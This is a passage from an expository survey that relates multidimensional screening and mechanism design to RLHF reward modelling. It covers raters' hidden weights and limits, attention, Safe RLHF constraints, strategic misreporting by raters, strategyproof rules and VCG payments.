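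Theorists have found other conditions that reduce the problem to one dimension. Yang (2021), in *Costly Multidimensional Screening*, considers a seller who could also sort people with a wasteful instrument, such as making them wait. If people's preferences over the product and over the wasteful instrument are positively correlated in a particular sense, the seller does best without that instrument. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, apply screening to companies that sell access to language models. The users differ in how much they value each of a continuum of tasks, but under an assumption about how computing produces results, one index per user is enough. The best contract sells each user a spending budget and lets them divide it among uses at cost.

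The running example of answers P, Q and R also has an index, as long as raters use only weighted sums. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be a rater's weights on accuracy and brevity. Because the three answers lie on a straight line, the sign of $2w_A - 3w_B$ decides all three comparisons. Group C's limit is a second characteristic that this index leaves out.

The index would also be of little use for other answers, because a comparison that trades accuracy for brevity at a different rate depends on a different combination of the weights.

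### Screening each dimension separately

When one index is not enough, the best mechanism can be very complicated. Even for a seller with two goods, it may include lotteries, such as a two-thirds chance of getting the first good, and may need infinitely many options. Lahr and Niemeyer (2024), in *Extreme Points in Multi-Dimensional Screening*, study the basic mechanisms from which one can build all the others. They find that these basic mechanisms have a simple description only when types are one-dimensional. This result also covers problems without payments.

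Carroll (2017), in *Robustness and Separation in Multidimensional Screening*, studies a seller who knows how buyers' values for each good are distributed, but not how the values for different goods are correlated. The seller judges each mechanism by its average profit under the worst pattern of correlation that fits what they know. Carroll proves that the simple approach of selling each good separately, with no bundle discounts, is then best.

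For example, suppose half of buyers value the first good at 1 and half at 3, and the same is true of the second good. Selling each good at 3 brings in 1.5 per buyer, or 3 in total, however the two values are correlated. A bundle priced at 4 brings in 4 per buyer if everyone who values one good at 3 values the other at 1. If the same people value both goods highly, only half of buyers take the bundle, and it brings in 2. In that case no mechanism earns more than 3, so none can guarantee more than separate prices do.

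Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, writes the guaranteed revenue for $K$ goods as

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_{p}\; p\,\big(1 - F_k(p)\big),$$

where $F_k(p)$ is the share of buyers who value good $k$ at less than $p$. The theorem assumes that a buyer's values for different goods simply add up, and that money enters as a further term. It also depends on the worst-case standard. A seller who had good evidence about the correlation could often earn more by bundling.

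A 2026 result is closer to rating, because the unknown is how a person trades one dimension against another. In *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (Zhang and Zhou, 2026), a firm divides resources among its divisions with the help of a manager who knows what each division needs. The firm has good estimates of how needs are distributed, but no idea how the manager weighs one division against another. The manager's payoff is

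$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, u_i(a_i, \omega_i),$$

where $a_i$ is what division $i$ gets, $\omega_i$ is its true need and $\lambda_i$ is the manager's private weight on it. If the firm knew the weights, it could give the manager one overall budget, so that asking for more for one division would mean giving up something for another. But a manager with a secret favourite could then send most of the money there. The alternative is to decide each division's allocation using only what the manager reports about that division.

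Zhang and Zhou give conditions under which this separate treatment is the best the firm can guarantee, with or without payments. One is that managers with the same needs but different weights are all most tempted by the same false report. The other is that the possible preferences are rich enough to include one that sums up the temptations of all the rest. If different weights tempt managers towards different false reports, the firm can sometimes do better by also screening for the weights.

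The result requires that the weights not affect the designer's goal. This suits a developer who wants raters' knowledge, such as which response contains errors, and regards their priorities as a distraction, but not one who wants to learn and serve those priorities. The result also does not justify adding up separate grades for accuracy and brevity, which Smith and Dyer showed can put answers in the wrong order.

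### From buyers to raters

Several researchers have connected RLHF with mechanism design. Rawat lists payment rules for combining several parties' reward models, training methods that discourage false preference reports, and older schemes that pay people for subjective answers nobody can check. Bergemann and colleagues apply screening to buyers of language model access. But no published paper appears to treat reward modelling as multidimensional screening. The table below is therefore an analogy, and parts of it fail.

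| Screening | Rating | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's hidden tastes | Rater's hidden weights and limits | Yes |
| Price | Rate at which a comparison exchanges one attribute for another | Yes, if the developer can measure the attributes |
| Quantity bought | Label | Partly, since a label has only two values |
| Payment that depends on the choice | Fee or wage | Usually not |
| Buyer receives what they chose | Rater moves on to the next task | Usually not |
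| Different outcomes for different buyers | One model for everyone | Only if the developer personalises |

The part of the theory that carries over to raters is in the first three rows. Take three raters whose weights on accuracy and brevity are (3, 1), (5, 2) and (7, 3), the same numbers as the three buyers. (The weights need not add to 1, because larger weights mean more decisive choices.) Suppose one answer is one point more accurate than another but two points less brief. All three raters value the difference at exactly 1, so under the Bradley–Terry model each picks the more accurate answer 73% of the time, and repeating this kind of comparison will never tell them apart. If the more accurate answer is only one point less brief, the raters value the difference at 2, 3 and 4, and pick that answer 88%, 95% and 98% of the time.

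The rate of exchange between attributes therefore works like a price. If longer answers in a dataset are always more accurate by about the same amount per point of brevity lost, the labels identify only one combination of the two weights, no matter how many labels there are. A developer can learn more by including pairs with different rates and recording who judged them. Learning from ratings is still slower than learning from sales. One purchase of 2 units at a price of 1 shows that $a - 2b = 1$, whereas a rater has to judge many similar pairs before the 73% becomes visible.

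The match is worse for payments. In a shop, the higher price of a larger quantity keeps some buyers from choosing it. Raters usually earn the same flat fee or hourly wage whichever response they prefer, so their pay gives different types no reason to choose differently. It also gives them no reason to lie, whereas a buyer with strong tastes gains by passing for one with weak tastes, which is why the seller has to leave that buyer an information rent.

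Some companies do pay bonuses, usually to encourage care. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models raters who either judge a pair properly or pick at random to save effort. The company checks a sample of each rater's labels and bases pay on the results. Checking labels against an expert's choices works poorly because a careful rater may legitimately disagree with the expert, so the researchers propose checking whether raters are consistent with themselves. As the number of checked labels $n$ grows, the company's loss from not seeing quality directly shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ if pay rises steadily with measured quality, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ with an all-or-nothing bonus. These contracts address hidden effort, which economists treat separately from hidden tastes, so two careful raters who put opposite weights on the attributes would earn the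 same bonus. A bonus for agreeing with the expert would be worse for learning about tastes, since it would pay raters to predict the expert's choice instead of making their own.

Screening does not need money, however. Valenzuela-Stookey (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Multi-Dimensional Allocation and the Value of Choice*, considers a hospital that assigns cases to doctors whose preferences it does not know. Each doctor picks one set of possible caseloads from a menu, and the hospital must give the doctor a caseload from that set. The choice reveals something about the doctors' preferences because those who misrepresent them risk ending up with cases they like less.

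Unlike the buyers in screening theory, paid raters seldom keep what they choose. Someone who judges two answers to a stranger's tax question will not use either answer, so a careless or insincere label does them no harm. A chatbot user who picks between two answers to their own question is closer to a buyer, since they keep the answer they chose. Raters may also care about how the finished model behaves. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assumes that they do. Caring about the model's behavior would give raters a stake in the outcome but also a possible motive to misreport.

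Buyers can also decline to buy anything, and the seller then learns that nothing on the menu was good enough. A rater who has to choose between two answers produces the same kind of label whether they find both unacceptable or like both.

The biggest difference is that standard RLHF produces one outcome for everyone. In the first example, buyer 1 takes two units and buyer 3 takes six, and neither purchase changes what the other gets. In RLHF, each rater's labels affect the responses that all users receive, much like votes in an election. Even a developer who knew every rater's weights exactly would have to choose among P, Q and R for a group that disagrees, and screening theory offers no rule for choosing.

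The comparison with a shop becomes much closer if a developer trains several models and lets users choose among them, such as one that gives long, accurate answers and one that gives short ones. Users then have a reason to choose according to their own weights, because they will receive answers from the model they pick. But as with any single choice from a menu, people may pick the same model for different reasons, as groups A and C do when they choose P over Q.

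## What happens to limits that raters keep to themselves?

Some of a rater's private constraints are acceptance limits, like group C's refusal of anything with accuracy below 6. Others are attention limits, which restrict what a rater can notice or check in the time available. Developers add instruction limits when they tell raters to reject certain content or skip certain tasks. A comparison label doesn't show which of these limits influenced it.

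### Acceptance limits

R lies midway between P and Q on both attributes, so any weighted sum gives R the average of the other two scores and can't rank it first. Group C does rank it first, because of its limit. Without that limit, both group C and the fitted score would put Q first. A score with a penalty for low accuracy reproduces group C's actual ranking:

$$u_C = 0.5\,a + 0.5\,b - M\cdot \mathbf{1}[a < 6].$$

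Here $a$ is accuracy, $b$ is brevity, and the last term subtracts $M$ when accuracy falls below 6. With $M = 5$, R scores 6.0, P scores 5.5 and Q scores 1.5. Any $M$ above 1 gives the same ranking, and the limit could be anywhere above 5 and up to 7.

Raters with no limit could make the same choices. Suppose a rater values accuracy levels of 5, 7 and 9 at 0, 3 and 4, and each point of brevity at 0.5. R is then worth 5.5, P 5 and Q 4. Raising accuracy from 5.9 to 6.1 might matter little to this rater, but for group C it makes an unacceptable answer acceptable.

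Pooling hides limits even more thoroughly. Suppose raters compare answers of varying accuracy with a polite refusal, and each rater picks the answer only if it meets their personal minimum. The minimums vary around 6 in a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve that here puts 90% of them between 3 and 9. The share of raters who choose an answer with accuracy $a$ is then

$$\sigma(a - 6),$$

which is 27% at accuracy 5, 50% at 6 and 73% at 7. But this is also the Bradley–Terry formula for identical raters who have no minimum, gain one unit of reward from each point of accuracy, and like a refusal as much as an answer at 6. A population of people with sharp limits thus produces the same smooth slope as a population with graded tastes.

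Raters with limits and raters with graded tastes need different models. Suppose one policy always gives answers with accuracy 7, and another gives accuracy 5 half the time and 9 the other half. Both have the same average reward under the fitted score, but if raters have limits, the first policy satisfies them 73% of the time and the second only 61%. Showing the same rater answers at several accuracy levels would help distinguish the two groups, because a rater with a limit switches from choosing the refusal to choosing the answer at one level, while a rater with graded tastes makes mixed choices near 6.

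### Buyers with private budgets

Sellers face the same ambiguity when buyers have hidden budgets. *The Optimal Mechanism for Selling to a Budget-Constrained Buyer* (Che and Gale, 2000) compares two populations. In one, everyone has 2 to spend, and their valuations of the good are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the other, everyone values the good at 2, but budgets are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a price of 0.3, 70% of people buy in either population, and the shares match at every other price up to 1.

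The best way to sell still differs between the two cases. When values vary, the seller should charge 0.5, which earns 0.25 per buyer on average. When budgets vary, the seller does better to sell chances of getting the good, at a price of $2x$ for a probability of $x$. Each chance is worth its price to the buyer, so buyers can spend their whole budgets, and the seller earns 0.5 per buyer on average. Che and Gale conclude that the seller can't treat the smaller of value and budget, or any other single function of the two, as the buyer's type.

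When buyers differ in both how much they value a good and how much they can spend, the same purchase can reflect a low value or a small budget. If values and budgets range evenly and independently from 0 to 1, the best price list charges about 0.20 for a 50% chance of getting the good. Some people who buy this chance value the good at about 0.42 and have money left over, while others value it more but have only 0.20 to spend. Similarly, a vote against Q can reflect a strong preference for accuracy or a minimum that Q fails to meet.

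A second instrument can separate a buyer's budget from the value they place on the good. Che and Gale consider a seller who asks buyers to post a cash bond equal to their stated budget, which prevents them from overstating it. Suppose each buyer's budget is 2 minus their value for the good, and the seller charges 2 minus the bond. Everyone then posts the largest bond they can and pays exactly their value. The bond helps because buyers with more money value the good less, and it adds nothing if richer buyers tend to value the good more.

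Without such help, the best menu can be very complicated. In *Evaluating the Performance of Approximation Mechanisms under Budget Constraints*, Carbajal and Mu'alem (2026) show that a fairly small menu can come arbitrarily close to the best revenue if values and budgets lie between known positive bounds. Without those bounds, no finite menu can guarantee any positive fraction of the best revenue, even when values and budgets are independent.

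These results concern revenue, and raters don't post bonds, but a developer similarly needs a second kind of question. If the developer asked raters whether each answer is acceptable at all, as well as which one is better, it would learn that 30% of them reject Q.

### Differences that raters don't notice

Raters may also miss a difference that would matter to them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of choosing one answer over another as

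$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that a rater would find after careful study, $\beta$ measures how much attention the rater gives the comparison, and $\eta$ is a default bias towards one answer, for example because of its position or format. The equation draws on the theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of gathering information. In that theory, $\beta$ is high when information is easy to gather.

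Suppose an answer about taxes contains a wrong figure that makes it 4 units worse than another answer, but few raters check figures, so $\beta$ is 0.05. The log-odds are 0.2, and 55% of raters pick the correct answer. The split is also 55 to 45 if two answers differ by only 0.2 and raters examine them fully, so $\beta$ is 1. Xing calls the first comparison "hard because hidden" and the second "hard because close". Fitting a Bradley–Terry model gives a gap of 0.2 in both cases.

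If raters give every comparison the same attention, the fitted rewards shrink or stretch but keep their order. Uneven attention can change the order. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The last figure might be higher because B and C have the same layout, which makes the difference between them easy to spot. Most raters choose the better answer in each pair, but B has a Borda count of 1.28 and A has 1.20, so the reward model ranks B first. This happens even though all raters would agree on the correct ranking after careful study.

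Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Xing proves that any set of rewards can fit the choice probabilities if the default pulls can take any value. Even without default pulls, any set of rewards that agrees with the majority on each comparison can fit them for some levels of attention, so A's true reward could be 100 instead of 2.

Low attention also makes labels less informative. If one of two answers is better by 1 unit, Xing's lower bound for identifying it with a 5% error rate is 4 labels when $\beta$ is 1 and 325 when $\beta$ is 0.1. If $\beta$ is 0, no number of labels is enough.

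Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Removing ties and pairs with few votes left 15,001 votes on 32 models. A single score per model failed to explain 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, while sampling noise would be expected to produce 2.5% ($p = 0.008$). The misfit was small, and counting ties as half-wins weakened the result. Xing acknowledges that pooling different people and prompts could produce the same pattern, so the test is better evidence against a single score than for the attention model.

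Response times may help distinguish close comparisons from hidden ones. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference, but average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. But judging an essay is a different task, and a rater who never looks for a hidden error may also answer quickly.

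### What hurried and non-expert raters miss

Citations are a good test of attention because checking one properly means opening the source. *Search Arena* (2025) collected over 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported its claim. Supporting and irrelevant citations were associated with similar increases in an answer's chance of winning, with Bradley–Terry coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27. Contradictory citations had no significant association. These are correlations, but they suggest that many users counted citations without checking them.

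Other raters did better. In *SciArena* (2025), people comparing answers to questions about scientific literature clearly preferred citations that matched the claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. A reader can spot that mismatch without opening a source, so the finding is consistent with raters focusing on errors that are easy to check.

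Some errors take expertise to see. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowdworkers with experts on replies to people who had shared their troubles. In 48% of the conversations where experts judged the reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) checked 108 error marks by crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task and judged only 45.3% correct.

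More time doesn't necessarily fix this. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who reviewed AI-generated suggestions, some with deliberate errors. Reviewers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three items and 48 seconds on each of the rest, and about as long on incorrect suggestions as on correct ones. They caught spelling-type errors, such as confused digits, most easily, and fixed them 82% of the time. But people who spent longer on the task overall also changed more things that were already right.

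Commercial raters can face tight deadlines. Casilli's (2025) *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* reprints a newspaper report about a rater of Google's AI products whose time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google replied that such ratings help it measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its models. The case therefore illustrates raters' working conditions but doesn't establish a flaw in a reward model's training data.

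### Abilities that raters can hide

A developer who knew what each rater could check would know whose labels to trust on which tasks. Economists have recently begun to study this kind of private information. *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) models an agent who privately knows which options are available, such as which designs an engineer could build. The agent can hide an option but can't invent one, and once the agent reveals an option, everyone knows what it would yield.

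In this setting, an agent with many options who pretends to have few gets the same payoff as an agent who really has few. In ordinary screening, by contrast, a buyer with strong tastes who imitates one with weak tastes gets more out of the same purchase than the weak-taste buyer would. Because the agent here has no such advantage, the principal, who makes the decision, can obtain full disclosure just by ensuring that revealing more options never leaves the agent worse off.

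Suppose a company would choose a design that gives a less capable engineer a payoff of 4. A more capable engineer has the same designs plus one that automates part of the job, and the company's preferred use of it would give that engineer only 2. The more capable engineer would rather hide the extra design and collect 4. To prevent this, the company must promise both engineers the same payoff, between 2 and 4. If the extra design would instead raise the engineer's payoff to 5, the company could act as if it knew every design from the start. Gan and Li prove that the best rule always combines these two approaches, with the company acting as if fully informed over some ranges of ability and keeping the engineer's payoff constant over the others.

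The comparison with raters is only an analogy, but a useful one. A rater who can run code or read medical papers may hide this ability if revealing it brings harder tasks for the same pay. Pretending to have the ability is harder when the developer asks for evidence, such as the line of code that fails. But anyone can give a bare preference label without checking anything. Gan and Li assume a more capable agent has every option a less capable one has, but one rater may understand code and another medicine.

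### Limits that the instructions impose

Developers know the limits in the instructions because they wrote them, but they may not know how those limits affect the data. Android Authority, summarising a TechCrunch report, says that reviewers of Google's Gemini chatbot were previously told to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked. Under such a rule, only people who consider themselves qualified label specialist questions, while without it the data also include guesses.

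Instructions can also tell raters to reject certain answers, such as any that give medical advice. A vote against such an answer may then reflect the rule rather than the rater's own preference. Asking raters separately whether the answer breaks the rule avoids this confusion.

### A separate model for safety limits

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers separate questions to train a language model to be helpful within a safety limit. The crowdworkers first labeled each response safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. They then compared responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons were used to train an ordinary reward model $R$, and the harmlessness data to train a cost model $C$, which gives more harmful responses higher numbers.

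The safe and unsafe labels provide something that comparisons can't, a zero point. For each response $y$, let $s(y)$ be +1 if it is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. The cost model's loss includes the usual comparison term and also

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y)\,C(y)\big),$$

which pushes the cost of unsafe responses above zero and that of safe responses below it. It works as if every response also faced an imaginary one exactly on the boundary.

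Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but this is hard to enforce in reinforcement learning. They required it only on average, with a margin $d$ that they set by hand:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0.$$

Training maximises $R - \lambda C$, raising the weight $\lambda$ while the average cost is too high and lowering it once the model meets the limit. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. With very high or very low weights, training sacrificed one goal to the other, and moderate weights still did worse than the adjustable one.

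The researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. The constraint doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the researchers added new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers before the second and third rounds. Asking about helpfulness and safety separately also made raters more consistent. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

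A limit on an average can allow many violations. In the running example, a model that gives P a quarter of the time and Q the rest has an average accuracy of exactly 6, but group C would reject three quarters of its answers. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove this more generally for fine-tuning, which is further training that can make a model less safe. For example, if the average loss of safety must not exceed 0.1, 9% of cases can still have a loss above 1. They instead limit the share of safety examples on which the loss exceeds a threshold. The user has to choose both the threshold and the permitted share, which were 0.1 and 5% in their main experiments.

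Other researchers have changed parts of Safe RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the original method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a probabilistic guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable weight with a fixed penalty, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that process images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as it generates text. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the original cost model, combined with a safety threshold that the user specifies.

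Learning a constraint from preferences still requires choosing a threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) uses this approach with simulated robots, and its researchers normally set a different cost threshold for each task. When they used the same threshold for all six tasks, rewards on two of them fell to near zero with every method they tested.

A developer who wanted to respect group C's limit would therefore need to know both the attribute, accuracy, and the minimum, 6. The 14 harm categories don't include a general minimum for accuracy, so asking Safe RLHF's questions would not reveal it. The developer would also have to decide whose limits count. Requiring an accuracy of at least 6 in every answer rules out Q for everyone, although only 30% of raters reject it. If only 1% of raters had that limit, the same constraint would let them veto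 an answer that most other people might prefer.

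## Would raters who care about the outcome report truthfully?

A rater who cares how the finished model behaves may have a reason to choose the answer they don't prefer, unlike one who judges answers by an unstated limit but still chooses the answer they prefer.

Suppose the developer in the running example deploys whichever answer gets the highest score. If everyone reports their real ranking, the Borda counts are 1.3 for R, 1.1 for P and 0.6 for Q, so R wins. Now suppose everyone in group A chooses Q over R, as if their ranking were P, Q, R instead of P, R, Q. The counts become 1.1 for P, 1.0 for Q and 0.9 for R. Because the fitted score follows the Borda count, P now wins. Group A gets an answer worth 6.9 to them instead of 6.4, while the other two groups each get an answer worth less to them than R.

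P overtakes R only if more than 20% of all raters switch, which is over half of group A. Other groups can also respond. If group B expects the lie and falsely reports R, Q, P, the counts are 1.2 for R, 1.1 for P and 0.7 for Q. R wins again, but 70% of raters have misreported their preferences.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that the developer has to choose incentives, sampling and an aggregation rule that still work when participants try to manipulate the result.

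### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if truthful reporting is every participant's best choice whatever the others report. Replacing the Borda count with another voting rule would not generally achieve this. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a strategyproof voting rule must be dictatorial, meaning it always picks the same voter's favourite. The theorem applies when the rule picks a single winner without using chance, at least three options can win, and voters may rank the options in any order.

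Relaxing a condition can help. With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, since voting for the worse option can never help the better one. Restricting the possible rankings also works. P, R and Q lie on a line from long to short, and each group in the running example likes answers less the further they are from its favourite. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that picking the median favourite is strategyproof for such preferences. In the example, 40% of raters favour P, 30% R and 30% Q, so the median is R. Group A's lie changes nothing because it still names P as the favourite, and naming a different favourite could only move the median away from P.

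Allowing chance helps less. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must pick at random among rules that each either follow one voter or only ever choose between two fixed options.

### How much damage can one rater do?

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, studies raters who each have private weights on known features and can label as if they had different weights. In one example, one rater cares only about the first of two features and another only about the second. Answer X has features (0.5, 0.5) and answer Y has (0.75, 0). Summed over both raters, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0.75, so X wins if both label truthfully. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, X's reported total falls to 0.5 and Y wins, which raises that rater's own value from 0.5 to 0.75.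 A rater can also gain from a similar lie under the max-min rule.

They also prove that a single strategic rater can destroy almost all the achievable value. Suppose ten honest raters each value answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0, while an eleventh values X at 0 and Y at 0.1. The developer estimates each person's rewards separately, allows estimates up to 10.5, and picks the answer with the highest sum. The eleventh rater chooses Y every time, as if some feature of Y mattered enormously to them, so the estimate of Y's value to them rises to the cap. The developer then picks Y, because its estimated total is 10.5 and X's is 10, and the true total value to the raters falls from 10 to 0.1.

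The proof concerns a method that estimates each rater's rewards and adds them up, which a developer needs to do to find the highest average. Ordinary pooling would resist this attack. The honest raters choose X 73% of the time, so X would win about 66% of all comparisons even if the eleventh rater always chose against it. Pooling counts each label once, which ignores how strong a preference is but also limits what anyone can gain by exaggerating.

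Strategyproof rules can give raters much less total value than the best available choice. Suppose each of ten raters has a personal favourite that is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all ten share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. Following one rater's report is strategyproof but gives a total of about 1, even if the rater is picked at random, while the shared choice gives 9.9. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with $k$ raters, no strategyproof method achieves more than $1/k$ of the best average value in the worst case.

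### A learner based on the median

To get around this result, they restrict the problem and settle for approximate strategyproofness. Their learner works in four steps:

1. It estimates each rater's weights from that rater's own labels.
2. It surrounds each estimate with a range of weights that the data do not rule out.
3. For each feature separately, it takes the median weight across raters.
4. It picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians in those ranges.

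If three raters give formality weights of 2, −1 and −3, the median is −1 and the model becomes less formal. The first rater can claim a weight of 100 without changing the median, but the average would rise from −0.7 to 32.

The guarantee assumes that a policy can raise or lower the average level of each feature without affecting the others. Under this assumption, only the sign of each median weight matters, and a rater who wants more of a feature can never get it by claiming to want less. But the assumption also removes the conflict in the running example, because all three groups would want the same answer if a model could be as accurate and as brief as possible at once. The theorem therefore covers people who disagree about whether they want more or less of a feature, such as formality, but not people who trade accuracy for brevity at different rates.

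With $d$ features and $n$ labels per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, provided that the comparisons are varied enough to cover every policy the learner might choose. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a similar factor for coverage, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}.$$

More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. With four times as many raters, each must label 16 times as many pairs to keep the second term from growing. Reducing the first term also requires the median weight to approach the average as the number of raters grows. The paper's proof assumes this for a broad class of distributions, but the assumption fails when opinions are skewed. If 60% of raters have a weight of −1 on some feature and 40% have a weight of 3, the average is 0.6, but the median stays at −1 however many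 people take part. The learner then follows the mild preference of the majority over the stronger preference of the minority, as the Borda count often does.

### Which truthful rules remain?

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) look for rules that are exactly strategyproof. They assume that people's values are linear in known features and that the model will face a known mix of choices between two answers. They show that every strategyproof rule amounts to giving each participant a menu of possible model behaviours and deploying their favourite. The menu depends only on what the others reported, so lying cannot get a participant a better option. Because there is only one model, all participants must have the same favourite on their respective menus, which is hard to arrange.

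Voting by issues is one family of rules under which such raters report truthfully. Each choice between two answers is settled by a separate vote, in which more support for an answer never lowers its chance of being given. The vote counts only which answer people prefer, not how strongly they prefer it. Random dictatorship is a special case that draws a participant at random and answers as that person would. A single model's answers are also random, so it can match the average effect of this lottery or come arbitrarily close.

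Standard RLHF can belong to this family. Suppose raters always choose the answer they prefer, and the model later faces the same mix of pairs and chooses with the probabilities that its scores predict. On average, the result is then the same as asking a random rater to choose each time. In the running example, with all three pairs equally common, users would get R 43% of the time, P 37% and Q 20%, and the average answer would be worth 6.48 to group A. If group A lied as before, 13 percentage points would move from R to Q, and the average value to group A would fall to 6.42.

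So the same lie helps group A when the developer deploys only the top answer but hurts it when the model answers in proportion to votes. Training with a KL penalty falls between these two cases. Suppose the reference policy gives P, Q and R equally often. With $\beta = 1$, lying lowers group A's average from 6.49 to 6.42. With $\beta = 0.1$, which lets training follow the scores much more closely, lying raises the average from 6.43 to 6.68.

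When choices are noisy, raters again have an incentive to misreport, this time by exaggerating. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest rater who values X one point more than Y chooses X 73% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rater who cares about the outcome always gains by exaggerating the preference a little more, so no degree of exaggeration is best. It is debatable whether consistently picking the answer they prefer counts as lying, but the labels do overstate the strength of the preference.

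Truthful rules can also produce poor outcomes. A random dictatorship can lose nearly all of the achievable average value when a few people feel strongly about something and almost everyone else mildly prefers the opposite. The researchers did not find this pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, where random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible value. But on the language model data, which covered 2,387 people, random dictatorship, standard RLHF and the model with the highest average value each left some people worse off than a coin flip between the two answers would have. These calculations use weights fitted to people's recorded choices, so they assume that those choices were honest.

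Truth-telling is also safe in the setting of *The Alignment Game* (2025), where two parties repeatedly select the outputs that a model learns from. The paper proves that neither can improve the long-run result for itself by misreporting its preferences.

### Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments

Charging participants money makes it possible to choose the outcome with the highest total value and still have them report truthfully. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, each participant reports how much every possible outcome is worth to them, and the organiser picks the outcome with the highest reported total. Each participant then pays an amount equal to the loss their presence causes the others, which is the highest total the others could have had without that participant minus the total they get from the chosen outcome.

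Take one rater from each group in the running example, count their values as money, and let the limit of the rater from group C reduce Q's value to them by 5:

| Rater | P | Q | R | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 0 |
| B | 4.1 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 0 |
| C | 5.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 1 |
| Total | 16.5 | 14.5 | 18.0 | |

R has the highest total. Without rater C, the other two would have had Q. Q is worth 13 to them together and R is worth 12, so C pays the difference of 1. Removing A or B would not have made the remaining two better off, so A and B pay nothing.

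Suppose A claims that P is worth 9 instead of 6.9. P's total rises to 18.6 and P wins, which is worth 0.5 more to A. But B and C now get 9.6 instead of 11.6, so A pays 2 and loses 1.5 overall.

The general argument is short. Let $v_j(y)$ be the value that person $j$ reports for outcome $y$, and let $y^*$ be the chosen outcome. If person $i$ is truthful, their value minus their payment is

$$\Big[v_i(y^*) + \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(y^*)\Big] - \max_y \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(y).$$

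Person $i$ cannot affect the last term. When $i$ reports truthfully, the mechanism maximises the total in the bracket, so no lie can make it larger. The second-price auction is a special case, in which the winner pays 4 because the item would otherwise have gone to a bidder who values it at 4.

This argument holds however many attributes, private weights and limits a rater has, because the mechanism uses only the rater's final value for each outcome. VCG avoids the difficulties of multidimensional screening because people report their values in full and the organiser wants to maximise total value rather than revenue.

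Those conditions are demanding. No rater can list a value for every possible response. The values must also be measured in money, and fitted rewards are not. Comparison data lacks a zero point, but that does not matter here, because adding a constant to one person's values changes neither the outcome nor the payments. Finally, each person must know their own values without needing information that others hold, since otherwise an impossibility result can apply.

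### Payments for fine-tuning

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies VCG to groups that share the cost of one language model, such as departments of a company or hospitals in one city. Each group reports its size and a reward model. A reward model is close to the full report that VCG needs, because it gives a value for any response. The provider then trains the language model to maximise the groups' total reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

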